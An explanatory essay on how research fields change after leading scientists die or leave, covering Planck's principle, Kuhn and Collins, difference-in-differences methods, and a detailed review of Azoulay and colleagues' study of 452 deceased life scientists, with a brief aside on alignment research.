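# What happens to a research field when its leading scientists die or leave

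## Planck's remark, attention space and how a death can serve as an experiment

When a leading scientist dies or leaves a field, the field loses that person's work and their influence over what others choose to work on. Economists and sociologists have studied what happens next, and the best-known result comes from the life sciences. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) followed the research areas of 452 eminent scientists who died while still active. Afterwards, the scientists' co-authors published less in those areas, while people who had never written with them published more, and their papers were often highly cited.

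Here, a star scientist is a researcher in the top few percent of a field by citations, funding, patents or honours. A collaborator is anyone who co-authored a paper with the star before the star died or left. An outsider is a researcher who had not co-authored with the star and had published little or nothing in the star's subfield. A subfield is a narrow set of papers on closely similar topics, and entry occurs when people not previously active in a subfield publish in it.

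### Planck's remark

Max Planck, the German physicist who started quantum theory, wrote in *A Scientific Autobiography*, published in English in 1949, that "a new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents", but because the opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up used to it. This claim is now called Planck's principle.

Planck was writing about a quarrel over heat that came before quantum theory. He held that the flow of heat from a hot body to a cold one is irreversible, in the sense that nothing anyone does can completely undo it. Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach, all much better known than he was, saw no basic difference between heat passing to a lower temperature and a weight sinking to a lower height. Planck thought he had a conclusive proof, but found that he could not get a hearing against men of their authority.

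Planck's own account of the dispute fits his remark rather badly. He says physicists came round to his view because Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory supplied quite different reasons for it, and that his own contribution turned out to be superfluous. Planck had been somewhat hostile to the atomic theory at the time. He took the increase of entropy (the quantity that measures irreversibility) to be a law without exceptions, while Boltzmann took it to be a matter of probability. A few years later Planck changed his mind and built the theory behind his radiation law on Boltzmann's approach. When he presented the radiation formula in October 1900, two experimenters thought their measurements contradicted it, but they soon found a mistake in their calculations and withdrew the objection. Planck was generalising from a dispute that had hurt him, and the same few pages of his book contain counterexamples.

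The familiar short version of Planck's remark, that science advances one funeral at a time, goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson. In the post *Adage*, the quotation researcher O'Toole (2017) found that Samuelson used the phrase "funeral by funeral" in 1975 and credited Planck. The phrase also appears in the 1976 edition of Samuelson's economics textbook, in a passage on how long Keynes's ideas took to become conventional. Planck's sentence covers both the deaths of the old and the education of the young, but the proverb keeps only the deaths. It also suggests that a single funeral might make a difference, which Planck never said.

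### Normal science and paradigms

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, quoted Planck's remark and disputed the lesson people usually draw from it. Kuhn thought scientists could resist a new theory all their lives without violating scientific standards. Scientists who trust the existing theory to solve its remaining problems keep working on them, and without that trust nobody would push a theory far enough to discover where it fails. He also thought most scientists can be won over, a few at a time, even if some of the older ones hold out until they die.

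Kuhn's more lasting contribution here is the distinction between normal science and paradigm change. In *The Route to Normal Science*, an early chapter of the same book, he used the word paradigm for a scientific achievement that is impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and that leaves those followers plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* was one. Before Newton, several schools disagreed about what light was, and each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Normal science is the research people do once they share a paradigm and no longer argue about foundations. A paradigm change replaces the shared achievement, as when physicists gave up Newton's particles of light for waves, and later the waves for photons.

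Planck's dispute was about the foundations of his field, but nearly all research, including that of the 452 life scientists, is normal science. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that personal standing should matter more in normal science than in a paradigm change. Paradigm changes are rare, and once one is under way, scientists who resist it have too much to lose. In normal science, no self-evident new truth settles which of several reasonable lines of research deserves people's time, so rivalry and reputation can have more influence on the choice.

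### Attention space

The American sociologist Randall Collins explained intellectual rivalry without assuming that anyone is stubborn. In *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), he traced networks of teachers and pupils among philosophers in Asia, the Islamic world and the West. The number of rival schools that lasted more than a generation or two was nearly always between three and six. He called this the law of small numbers and attributed it to limited attention space, meaning that an intellectual community can follow and argue about only a few positions at once. In *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, Collins (2002) describes how, when there are too many positions, some attract no pupils in the next generation and die out, even though their ideas may be good. His example is Schopenhauer, who lectured in Berlin in 1820, just as Hegel was becoming the philosopher everybody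 had to discuss. Hardly anyone noticed Schopenhauer, and his philosophy was taken for a variant of Fichte's. He gained attention in the 1850s and 1860s, after a reaction against Hegel had made room for other positions.

So someone who was already in the field may fill a vacated place. But Schopenhauer's chance came some twenty years after Hegel's death in 1831, when Hegel's position had lost its following. In Collins's theory, a place belongs to a position, which pupils can keep alive after the founder dies. The 2002 essay leaves out the natural sciences, but in the book Collins argues that since about 1600 scientists have agreed quickly on old results and disputed those at the research front, where the small-number limit still holds. Applying the theory to a narrow biomedical subfield over five or ten years seems reasonable, but Collins's own evidence concerns schools of philosophy that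 lasted for generations.

### Three claims inside the proverb

People who repeat Planck's line about funerals may mean that old scientists refuse new ideas, that eminent scientists deter entrants, or that attention is scarce. Each of these claims could be true without the others, and they imply different outcomes when a star scientist dies or leaves.

The first explanation is that new ideas spread because the people who reject them die off. If so, one death should change very little, since it removes one sceptic among many. Change should come slowly, as a whole generation dies off, and a scientist's age should matter more than fame. The people who take the field in a new direction should mostly be younger scientists who trained in it. This explanation gives researchers from neighbouring subjects no reason to enter the field soon after a star's death. According to Azoulay and colleagues, studies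 of whether older scientists were slower to accept major new theories have given it little support.

Deterrence occurs when outsiders stay out of a field because its star has a say over grants and journals, or because they doubt they could win an argument with the leading authority. This can happen even if the star is open-minded. Planck's complaint was partly about deterrence, since he blamed his opponents' authority as much as their obstinacy. If deterrence is at work, outsiders should begin to arrive fairly soon after the star has gone, whatever the star's age, and in greater numbers where the star was more eminent. Fewer should come where the star's old allies still control the money and the journals.

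If attention is scarce, a star can crowd out other researchers without intimidating them. Readers, referees and conference organisers can keep up with only so much work, and the star's takes up a good part of their attention. After the star dies, that attention goes to someone else, who could as easily be a former student or an established rival as an outsider. Total activity in the subfield need not rise, because one line of work gains the attention another has lost. If the star's followers keep the star's intellectual position going, no attention becomes available for other work.

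Deterrence and scarcity are hard to tell apart in practice, because either could explain why newcomers enter a field after its star dies. The most useful clues are who the newcomers are and whether their work adds to the field's total output or only replaces what the star's circle used to produce.

The three can also be told apart when a star leaves without dying. A scientist who emigrates and goes on publishing still takes up attention and can answer a challenger in print, but no longer sits on the local committees. A scientist who publicly gives up a line of work frees the attention and leaves the line without its best defender. Such a scientist is also a convert, and converts should be rare if the refusal claim is right.

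### Why a death helps

Comparing fields that have a star scientist with fields that have none cannot show whether stars keep people out. Able scientists pick promising subjects, and their success then brings in money and students, so the two kinds of field differ in almost everything that affects how many people work in them.

Comparing a single field before and after its star dies or leaves is better, but subfields naturally grow and then decline. In the raw averages that Azoulay and colleagues report, publications in subfields whose stars died peaked about two years before the death and then fell. Similar subfields whose stars survived followed much the same pattern. Anyone who looked only at the first group would therefore have blamed the death for a decline that would have happened anyway.

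Another problem with voluntary departures is that a star's reason for leaving may also explain what happens next in the old field. A star may move on because the subject has gone stale or because something better has come up. Untimely deaths mostly avoid this problem, since the date of a heart attack is unrelated to whether a subfield is about to grow. "Untimely" here means that the scientist was still publishing or holding grants, and the median age at death among the 452 was 61. Sudden deaths make a cleaner test, because a star with a long illness has time to arrange the succession, which Azoulay and colleagues call "intellectual estate planning".

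To account for the life cycle, researchers add a comparison group and use a method called difference-in-differences. The textbook case is David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage, which *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) summarises. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. Card and Krueger measured how employment in fast-food restaurants changed between February and November of that year, both there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania. They used the change in Pennsylvania to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise.

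For a dead star, the stand-in is a similar subfield whose star is still alive. The four numbers of articles below are invented.

| Outsiders' articles per year (invented figures) | Before the death | After the death | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subfield whose star died | 50 | 48 | −2 |
| Similar subfield whose star lived | 40 | 34 | −6 |

Comparing only the "after" column gives a difference of 14 articles, most of which was there beforehand. Comparing only the first row suggests that the death cost the subfield two articles a year. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

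(48 − 50) − (34 − 40) = −2 + 6 = 4

If the first subfield had declined like the second, outsiders would have written 44 articles a year in it. They wrote 48, so the estimated effect of the death is four extra articles a year, even though output in the subfield fell.

All of this depends on the parallel trends assumption, which *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) sets out along with the formula. The assumption is that without the event, the averages of the two groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can't verify this directly because they can't observe what would have happened without the death. They can check whether the two groups moved together in the years before it, which would support the assumption but not prove it.

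The estimated gain also depends on whether changes are measured in articles or in percent. The comparison subfield lost six articles, or 15 percent. If the bereaved subfield would also have lost 15 percent without the death, it would have ended at 42.5 articles, and the actual 48 is about 13 percent higher. If it would have lost six articles, the gain is about 9 percent. Azoulay and colleagues estimate proportional changes. The choice affects the result less when the two groups start at similar levels.

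A harder problem is that entrants may have left other subfields, including the one used for comparison. Suppose that two of the 48 articles came from people who would otherwise have written two articles in the comparison subfield. Without the death, the figures would have been 46 and 36, so the true gain is two, but the formula still gives four because it counts the move twice. Science as a whole has gained no articles. Using many comparison subfields for each death, as the life-science study does, greatly reduces this double counting. Even so, a rise in entry is evidence about where people work, and only weak evidence about how much research gets done overall.

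The method alone also cannot distinguish between the three claims, because a death removes the star's papers, opinions, committee seats and hold on readers' attention all at once. To separate the claims, researchers have to compare different deaths, such as those of more and less eminent stars.

### Why the question arises for alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend and detecting when they do not. Its methods include training techniques, tests of a model's behaviour, and mathematical theories of how a goal-directed system would act.

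Some prominent alignment researchers have left the companies where they worked, and others have given up the line of research that made them known. If their standing or the scarcity of attention had been keeping people away from neglected approaches, those with few people and little money relative to the leading ones, these departures might have made room for them. The evidence is bound to be weaker than in the life sciences, because there are far too few cases to average over, and because these researchers mostly chose to leave, often for reasons connected with the state of the work, and many still publish elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also advise against applying their findings to sciences organised differently from biomedicine, where most researchers cluster in small, fairly independent subfields. Alignment research that depends on a few companies' models and computing budgets may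 well be organised differently.

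## What happened to research fields after 452 leading life scientists died

The 452 scientists come from a list of 12,935 leading life scientists at American universities, hospitals and institutes, about 5 percent of the people in that line of work. Azoulay and colleagues listed scientists who met at least one of eight conditions. Five concern a whole career: very large total funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of academic biomedical research in the United States; very high citation counts; at least 17 patents; membership of the National Academy of Sciences; and membership of the National Academy of Medicine. The other three are awards and appointments that tend to come earlier, such as a post as a Howard Hughes investigator. The resulting group is mixed. It includes Jonas Salk, who developed a polio vaccine, but the least cited of the 452 had only 120 citations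 over a whole career.

The 452 are the stars who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. The 2003 cutoff left at least three years of later papers to study. On average, these stars had published 138 papers and received $16.6 million from the NIH. After a long illness, 229 of them died, while 185 died suddenly, and the circumstances of nearly all the other deaths are unknown. The causes of sudden death included heart attacks, car accidents, a drowning and a jellyfish sting. Azoulay and colleagues list all 452 scientists in an online appendix.

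### From one yeast paper to a subfield

Ira Herskowitz, a yeast geneticist at the University of California, San Francisco, died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. Five years earlier his laboratory had published an article in *Science* on the genes that budding yeast switches on when it forms spores. Herskowitz was the last author, a position customarily given to the head of the laboratory in the life sciences.

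Azoulay and colleagues looked up the article in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers, and collected the papers that its "related articles" function returned. They dropped reviews, editorials, papers in minor journals and anything published after 2006, and the remaining 72 papers make up one subfield.

The function compares the words in two papers' titles and abstracts, along with the subject headings that the library's indexers have given them. Azoulay and colleagues give the formula for the similarity of papers a and b:

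Sim(a, b) = Σⱼ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/fⱼ)

Here fⱼ is how common term j is in the whole database, and λ(j, x) grows with the number of times the term occurs in paper x. Two papers score highly when they often use the same rare terms. Sharing the name of a particular yeast protein adds much more to the score than sharing the word "protein", which adds very little. When PubMed's scores are rescaled so that Herskowitz's article is 100 percent related to itself, the second most closely related paper scores 94 percent and the most distant of the 72 scores 62 percent.

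The formula uses neither citations nor co-authorship. This is the method's main attraction, because the study is about who writes in a subfield and whom they cite, and defining subfields by citations would have partly determined the results in advance. Of the 72 papers, eight had an author who had worked with Herskowitz, and 22 cited the 1998 article.

Herskowitz was the last author of 12 papers in the five years before his death, so he has 12 subfields. The average star has about seven and the median star four. The subfields are very narrow, and what a biologist would call a field would contain a great many of them. About half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star have no papers in common.

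Azoulay and colleagues counted the papers published in each subfield each year. They left out the star's own papers, since otherwise the count would fall just because the star had stopped writing. They classed a paper as the work of collaborators if at least one of its authors was a known collaborator of the star, and as the work of non-collaborators otherwise. Collaborators accounted for about 11 percent of the papers published up to the star's death.

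The split between collaborators and non-collaborators is imperfect because Azoulay and colleagues could identify only authors who held posts at American medical schools or had NIH grants. Later papers by a star's co-author in Germany or at a drug company, for example, usually ended up in the non-collaborator group. If these unidentified co-authors also published less after the star's death, as the identified ones did, the reported rise among non-collaborators is slightly too small.

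### Finding subfields to compare

For every article by a star who died, Azoulay and colleagues searched the same journal and year for articles whose last author was a star who was still alive. They kept those with similar numbers of authors and citations and a last author at a similar career stage. The yeast article had ten such matches. One was about how the hepatitis C virus multiplies and dies off in patients, and its last author was Alan Perelson, a biophysicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had earned his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. Herskowitz's article had 514 citations by then and Perelson's had 344, which put both in the top 1 percent of articles of their age.

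PubMed's neighbours of Perelson's article make up a comparison subfield. It inherits 2003 as its date, although Perelson did not die.

Hepatitis C and yeast spores deliberately have little in common, because Herskowitz's death must not affect the comparison subfield. Azoulay and colleagues excluded any matched article that PubMed linked to the dead star's article or that shared an author with it. They also dropped about a quarter of the dead stars' articles because they had no match. That left 3,076 affected subfields and 31,142 comparison subfields, roughly ten for each affected one.

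The two groups look very similar. The affected subfields had an average of 76 papers by the year of the death and the comparison subfields had 77, even though the matching did not use subfield size.

The comparison group also controls for a bias in PubMed's function, which finds most of an article's neighbours among papers from about the same year. When Azoulay and colleagues ran it on 5,000 random articles, the number of related papers rose towards the article's publication date and fell afterwards. So some of the rise and decline in the raw averages comes from the algorithm, not from interest in the subject. A dead star's articles all date from the last five years of life, so the decline tends to begin around the time of death in both affected and comparison subfields.

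### The equation

Azoulay and colleagues estimate the effect of a death with this equation, in which i stands for a subfield and t for a year:

E[yᵢₜ | Xᵢₜ] = exp[β₀ + β₁·AFTERᵢₜ + β₂·AFTERᵢₜ·TREATᵢ + f(AGEᵢₜ) + δₜ + γᵢ]

- yᵢₜ is the number of papers in the subfield that year. The left-hand side is the number to expect, given everything on the right (Xᵢₜ for short).
- β₀ is a constant that sets the overall level.
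- AFTERᵢₜ is 0 up to the year of the death and 1 from the following year. In a comparison subfield it changes at the inherited date. Its coefficient β₁ captures whatever tends to happen around that date even when nobody dies.
- TREATᵢ is 1 for a subfield whose star died and 0 for a comparison subfield. The product AFTERᵢₜ·TREATᵢ is therefore 1 only after a real death, and β₂ is the estimate that the whole study is after.
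- f(AGEᵢₜ) is an adjustment for the subfield's age, counted from the year of the star's article. It takes account of the usual rise and decline.
- δₜ is an adjustment for the calendar year, since the number of journals and papers keeps growing.
- γᵢ is a separate level for each subfield. With this term in place, only changes within a subfield count, and lasting differences between subfields, such as the cost of equipment, drop out.

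Because the terms are in an exponent, they multiply the expected number of papers rather than adding to it. The β₂ estimate of 0.082 means the death multiplied the expected count by e^0.082, or about 1.086, a rise of 8.6 percent. The model applies the difference-in-differences method to proportional changes.

Economists often estimate percentage changes by taking the logarithm of the outcome. That fails here because 31 percent of the subfield-years have no papers, and zero has no logarithm. A Poisson model, the standard model for counts, estimates the proportional change directly and allows zeros. Its estimates are also sound when the counts do not follow a Poisson distribution, provided the equation for the average count is correct.

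Azoulay and colleagues group the subfields by star when they calculate margins of error, because subfields that lost the same star are not independent. Herskowitz's 12 subfields, for example, all lost their star on the same day. The study's statistical strength therefore depends on the 452 deaths rather than the number of subfields.

### Collaborators wrote less and other people wrote more

The table gives the main estimates of β₂, converted to percentages. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The last column shows the number of NIH grants supporting each group's papers.

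| Authors | Change in papers | 95 percent range | Change in NIH grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators of the star | −20.7% | −29% to −11% | −23% |
| Non-collaborators | +8.6% | +3% to +15% | +12% |
| Everyone | +5.2% | −1% to +11% | +5% |

The fall among collaborators agrees with a 2010 study of stars' co-authors by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang. The rise among non-collaborators, shown in the second row, was a new finding of the 2019 study. Collaborators write only about a ninth of a subfield's papers, so a 20.7 percent drop in their output reduces the total by a little over 2 percent, while an 8.6 percent rise in everyone else's adds between 7 and 8 percent. The net increase is about 5 percent, close to the estimate in the third row.

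That overall estimate is too imprecise to show that subfields grew, because its range just includes zero. It is fairly safe to conclude that the subfields did not shrink much after losing their star, and that different people were writing the papers.

Azoulay and colleagues also estimated the effect separately for each of the ten years before and after the death. Before the death, affected and comparison subfields followed similar trends. Afterwards, collaborators' output fell steadily further below that in the comparison subfields, while non-collaborators' output rose steadily further above it. After about five years, the extra papers by non-collaborators had fully made up for the missing ones by collaborators. The gradual rise in non-collaborators' output is unsurprising given how long it takes to win a grant, do the experiments and publish the results.

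Over all the years after a leading scientist's death, newcomers published an average of 8.6 percent more papers in affected subfields than in comparison subfields. Press accounts have sometimes misreported this effect. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) gave the 8.6 percent as annual growth, a rate that would double newcomers' output in under nine years.

### The increase by citation rank

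Azoulay and colleagues next sorted the non-collaborators' papers by how often other papers eventually cited them. They ranked each paper against all papers published the same year, using about 17 million articles from across the biomedical literature, so the stars' own subfields could have little effect on the benchmark.

| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Change in non-collaborators' papers |
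|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

The first three figures are indistinguishable from zero, but the last three can be distinguished from it. The figure for the top 1 percent is still uncertain, with a range of about 17 to 61 percent.

After a star's laboratory closed, the number of much-cited papers went up while the number of little-cited ones stayed the same. This pattern is the best reason to take the study seriously. If journals had merely filled the empty pages with whatever came in, the additional papers should have been ordinary or worse.

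Still, papers in the top 1 percent are so rare that even a large percentage increase adds few of them. By the year of the death, an affected subfield had accumulated an average of 1.3 such papers from non-collaborators, out of 68 papers. If one weights each band by the number of papers it held at that point, more than half of the additional papers fall between the 75th and 95th percentiles, and only about a tenth are in the top 1 percent. Most of the gain is therefore in good, well-used papers rather than landmark ones. Citations also measure use and attention, which may differ from quality.

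### What the new papers were about

People who entered a subfield after its star died worked on the same central questions as the star, rather than on side issues the star had neglected. Azoulay and colleagues divided the papers at the median similarity to the star's article. Papers above the median increased by about 10 percent, and those below it by a statistically uncertain 3 percent. The contrast was sharper when they used the papers' rank in PubMed's list instead of the similarity score. By that measure, the closer papers increased by 12 percent and the more distant ones did not increase.

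The additional papers drew on literature from outside the subfield, however. The number of papers that cited no other paper in the subfield rose by 14 percent, while the number that cited at least one did not rise. This is weak evidence of a snub, because papers without such references are not unusual. The subfields are so small that in the years before a star's death, only about 5 percent of a typical paper's references were to other papers in the subfield.

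Papers that cited none of the star's work increased by 16 percent, and papers that cited some of it increased by 8 percent. Azoulay and colleagues emphasise the first figure and conclude that most of the growth came from people who did not build on the star. That is a fair reading of which group grew faster, but many of the newcomers' papers did use the star's results.

The references were also more recent. The number of papers citing mainly newer work rose by 7 percent, while the number citing mainly older work did not increase. To check this without relying on references, Azoulay and colleagues dated each pair of subject headings by the first paper to carry both. A recent pair suggests a new combination of topics. The number of papers with recent pairs rose by 9 percent, and the number with old pairs rose by 3 percent, though the second estimate is uncertain.

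The new papers did not necessarily refute the old ones. All the growth was in the middle range of an index that measures how far a paper displaces the work it builds on. The most disruptive papers did not increase, and neither did those that most firmly consolidated existing work. Azoulay told Undark that an affected subfield is "still recognizably the same subfield" with different ideas coming in, and that he and his colleagues do not know whether the newcomers were turning against the star. The researchers did not interview any of the newcomers, some of whom may not have known that the star was dead.

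### Who wrote them

A rise among non-collaborators could come from the star's established rivals, who were already working on the same problems and no longer had to compete with the star. Azoulay and colleagues had expected something like this. To check, they calculated what share of each author's earlier papers was in the star's subfields, for every author they could identify.

After a leading scientist died, authors who had never published in the scientist's field wrote 12 percent more papers there. Authors with up to about 6 percent of their work in the field wrote 10 percent more, and those with between 6 and 37 percent showed no change. For specialists, with more than 37 percent, the estimate is a fall of 7 percent, but the numbers are small and the true figure could as easily be a rise. So most of the additional papers came from outsiders, and there is no sign that rivals took over.

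The change came largely from outsiders who had already published in another subject and brought their knowledge with them. Only about 1 percent of the papers were an author's first publication, and it is unclear whether the number of such papers increased at all. This pattern fits poorly with Planck's picture of a new generation taking over. It also conflicts with the simplest version of the attention space argument, in which the best-known surviving rival gets the vacant place.

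### What 8.6 percent amounts to

Non-collaborators published an average of 3.335 papers per subfield per year, across all subfields and years. An 8.6 percent increase is therefore 0.29 of a paper a year, or one additional paper per subfield every three and a half years.

This change is too small for anyone working in a single subfield to notice. But the average star had about seven subfields, most of which barely overlapped, so one death led to about two additional papers a year by non-collaborators, or about twenty over ten years. If the share of papers in the top 1 percent stayed the same as before the death, an average star's subfields together gained about one such paper every six years.

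Collaborators' output, by contrast, fell by 20.7 percent. They had been publishing about 0.6 papers per subfield per year, so the decline amounts to about one fewer paper per subfield every eight years.

Azoulay and colleagues also estimated the change as a number of papers, using ordinary least squares regression. They found an increase of 0.41 papers per subfield per year (12 percent of the average), or about one extra paper every two and a half years. The size of the estimate depends somewhat on the statistical model, but the rise is modest in both.

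In the American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), Azoulay said, "It's not a revolution," but added that 7 percent was still a lot of papers. That figure is for the overall growth of subfields, which is 5.2 percent in the published table.

### How well the result holds up

The appendix contains dozens of variations on the main estimate. The table shows the most important ones, all for papers by non-collaborators. "Clear" means that the 95 percent range excludes zero.

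| Version of the estimate | Change | Clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | +8.6% | Yes |
| Deaths after a long illness | +13.7% | Yes |
| Sudden deaths | +2.6% | No |
| Star died before the age of 61 | +11.4% | Yes |
| Star died at 61 or older | +0.9% | No |
| All of a star's subfields combined into one | +28.3% | Yes |
| Much larger subfields | +12.7% | Yes |
| One comparison subfield for each affected one | +5.0% | No |
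| No comparison subfields | +6.0% | No |
| Heart attacks left out | +9.7% | Yes |

The result for sudden deaths is the most troubling, because they are the cleanest test and yet they show hardly any rise in the number of papers. The gap between sudden and expected deaths might be chance, since it is about 1.7 times its standard error and researchers usually look for at least two. The gap is also in the opposite direction from what the obvious explanation would imply, since a star who had time to hand the subfield over to chosen successors should have left less room for outsiders. Even so, the headline figure of 8.6 percent depends mostly on the expected deaths, which are the less convincing evidence.

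The number of highly cited papers rose by similar amounts after sudden and expected deaths. Papers in the top 1 percent by citations increased by about 36 percent after sudden deaths and about 40 percent after expected ones. For papers in the 95th to 99th percentiles, the increases were 28 and 24 percent. The difference is among little-cited papers, whose number sudden deaths seem to have reduced by about a tenth. It is therefore considerably safer to claim that a star's death leads outsiders to publish more highly cited work than that it leads them to publish more overall.

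The main comparison shows no trends before the death. Trends do appear when Azoulay and colleagues leave out the comparison subfields and rely on stars who died in other years, so the comparison group is necessary. It also has to be large. With only one randomly chosen comparison subfield for each affected one, the estimate falls to 5 percent and is no longer clear, partly because there is far less data.

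A less obvious problem is how PubMed draws up its lists. The function starts from the 100 papers most similar to the star's article. If the star's group stops publishing, other people's papers could fill the free places without anybody having written more. Azoulay and colleagues discount this because the function leaves out papers below a minimum similarity even if its list is short, and because the least similar papers published after the death are about as close to the star's article in affected subfields as in comparison ones. They also built much larger subfields, averaging 891 papers, using a similarity threshold and no limit on the number of papers. The increase in these was 12.7 percent, which free places cannot explain, although activity had begun to pick up very slightly before the death.

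The stars who died and those who did not were each an author of about 15 percent of their subfield's papers. A difference in this share could have distorted the comparison. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) reports that the larger a star's share of a subfield's papers, the more likely attention to the subfield was to collapse.

When Azoulay and colleagues combine all the subfields around a star into one, papers by non-collaborators rise by 28 percent, while the fall among collaborators shrinks to about 11 percent and is no longer clear. They describe these results as quite similar to the main ones, apart from the collaborators. But 28 percent is more than three times the main estimate of 8.6 percent, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. One possible reason for the difference is that this version adjusts for the age of the star's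 career and not for the age of each subfield, so it may account less well for the usual rise and decline of subfields.

Other checks are reassuring. Azoulay and colleagues considered whether the stress of fighting off challengers might have killed some of the stars, which would reverse cause and effect, but the estimate rose slightly when they left out everyone who died of a heart attack. It also rose slightly when they left out articles from *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*, where a biologist's article might have had poor matches. The increase was about the same in subfields with many large clinical trials, which need more money and organisation than most biomedical research, as it was elsewhere. For the most distinguished stars, the academy members and Howard Hughes investigators, the estimate is only 3 percent, but its margin of error includes the main figure.

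Nearly the whole effect comes from stars who died before they were 61, and who might otherwise have led their subfields for another decade or more. The deaths of older stars made almost no difference. Of all the results, this one counts most against the proverb about funerals, because if science had to wait for the old to die, the deaths of the oldest stars should have mattered most. Older stars may already have been giving up control of their subfields, so that outsiders didn't have to wait for them to die, but the study has no direct evidence of that. But only about a fifth of the subfields belong to the older group, and the difference in effect between the two age groups, like the one between sudden and expected deaths, is about 1.7 standard errors.

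## Why outsiders waited, and where they still did not enter

Most of the extra papers in a dead star's subfields came from people new to the subject, who could presumably have entered earlier. To find out what had kept them away, Azoulay and colleagues split the subfields in half, for instance by how many citations the star had, and estimated the effect of a death separately in each half.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because differences in eminence, unlike the stars' deaths, were not more or less random. Scientists with very large grants may work on richer or more fashionable subjects, which could explain a bigger rise after their deaths. Azoulay and colleagues say the splits can document only correlations, not causal effects.

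Halving the sample also makes every estimate less precise. The published tables give a standard error for each half but no test of the gap between the two estimates. A rough check is to treat the halves as independent and divide the gap by its standard error, again with two as the threshold. But the study contains well over a dozen such splits, so one could easily pass this check by chance.

### Few of the stars held any office

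There is little evidence that stars used their positions to turn newcomers down. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH study section, which scores grant applications, and another three edited journals. When Azoulay and colleagues left these scientists out of the analysis, the results hardly changed.

That rules out blocking by stars who held office, but not by stars who reviewed manuscripts anonymously or spoke privately to editors, since the data cover neither activity.

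### Deterrence by eminence

If stars deter outsiders, entry should rise most after the most eminent stars die. Azoulay and colleagues measured eminence in four ways. The percentages are changes in the number of papers by non-collaborators after a star's death.

| Measure of the star's standing | Lower half | Upper half | Gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published | +6% | +12% | 0.9 |
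| Citations received | +4% | +13% | 1.5 |
| NIH funding received | +1% | +18% | 2.3 |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | +7% | +13% | 1.1 |

The rise is larger in the upper half on all four measures, though only the gap for funding is clearly more than noise. Scientists with many papers also tend to have many citations and large grants, so the measures overlap a good deal and are not independent confirmations.

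Azoulay and colleagues call this pattern "Goliath's shadow". They think a dominant scientist makes entering the field seem less worthwhile to outsiders, who then put it off or work on something else. Two results in their appendix help clarify this idea, though one of them doesn't fit it well.

A star's commitment to a subfield is the share of the star's own papers that fall in it. The rise after the loss of a star was nearly the same for stars who had put much of their work into the subfield (7 percent) as for those who had treated it as a sideline (6 percent). So the rise seems to depend on how prominent the star was in the subfield, and little on the star's commitment to it.

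The deterrence account does not fit well with the small and imprecise rise of 3 percent after the deaths of academy members and Howard Hughes investigators. If prestige deters outsiders, that rise should have been the largest. The rise was 17 percent after the deaths of stars who qualified both by a career total and by an early distinction, but the account still works better for eminence based on funding and citations than for eminence based on honors.

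Other explanations also fit the table. A star with very large grants leaves a lot of money for others to apply for, which might explain why the gap is widest for funding. Scarce attention could also explain the results. Counts of papers can't settle whether outsiders were deterred, because that depends on what they were thinking.

The preferred explanation also changed as the study developed. In a July 2015 draft, Azoulay and colleagues found no evidence that entry depended on the star's citations or publications, and they favoured indirect control by the star's surviving collaborators. By December 2015 they were reporting that the star's importance to the subfield mattered, and the published article puts eminence first. The explanation is much less settled than the rise among non-collaborators, which was about 8 percent in all of these versions.

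### Subfields that stayed closed

Some subfields attracted few newcomers even after the star was gone. Azoulay and colleagues looked at whether outsiders were kept out by a subfield's unusual coherence or by surviving collaborators who controlled money or journals. They limited this part of the analysis to the more-cited half of the stars, reasoning that hardly anyone entered the other subfields.

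They measured coherence in three ways:

- **Topical closeness.** They ranked the papers published before the death by similarity to the star's article and took the score of the 25th. A high score means that many papers crowd around the same topic. The choice of the 25th was arbitrary, as they admit.
- **Self-citation.** This is the share of references, in papers from the last five years before the death, that point to other papers in the subfield.
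- **Co-author cliques.** Take any three authors of whom at least two pairs have written together. The trio is closed if the third pair has too. The measure, called the clustering coefficient, is the proportion of such trios that are closed.

The clique measure is open to doubt. A paper with three authors makes a closed trio by itself, so two laboratories that each publish one such paper and never work together get the highest possible score. The score falls if one scientist then writes with both laboratories. A high score may therefore indicate either separate teams or a close-knit circle, and separate teams would not obviously be harder for a newcomer to join.

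To measure indirect control, Azoulay and colleagues counted the star's collaborators who had served on NIH panels in the five years before the death. They also calculated the share of the subfield's NIH funding that went to collaborators. They had no usable data on editorial boards, so they counted the editorials and comments that collaborators had written. To test this substitute measure, they checked whether the stars themselves had been editors. Every dead star with five or more editorials had been one, compared with only one of 50 randomly sampled stars with none.

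The table shows the change in non-collaborators' papers where each obstacle was low and where it was high. The last two columns come from the appendix to Azoulay and colleagues, which repeats the analysis for the less-cited stars.

| Obstacle | More-cited stars: low | More-cited stars: high | Less-cited stars: low | Less-cited stars: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical closeness | +22% | +7% | +4% | +2% |
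| Self-citation | +17% | +10% | −2% | +14% |
| Co-author cliques | +14% | +7% | −2% | +5% |
| Collaborators' editorials | +16% | +9% | −4% | +7% |
| Collaborators on NIH panels | +14% | −8% | 0% | +16% |
| Collaborators' share of NIH funding | +19% | +9% | +3% | +6% |

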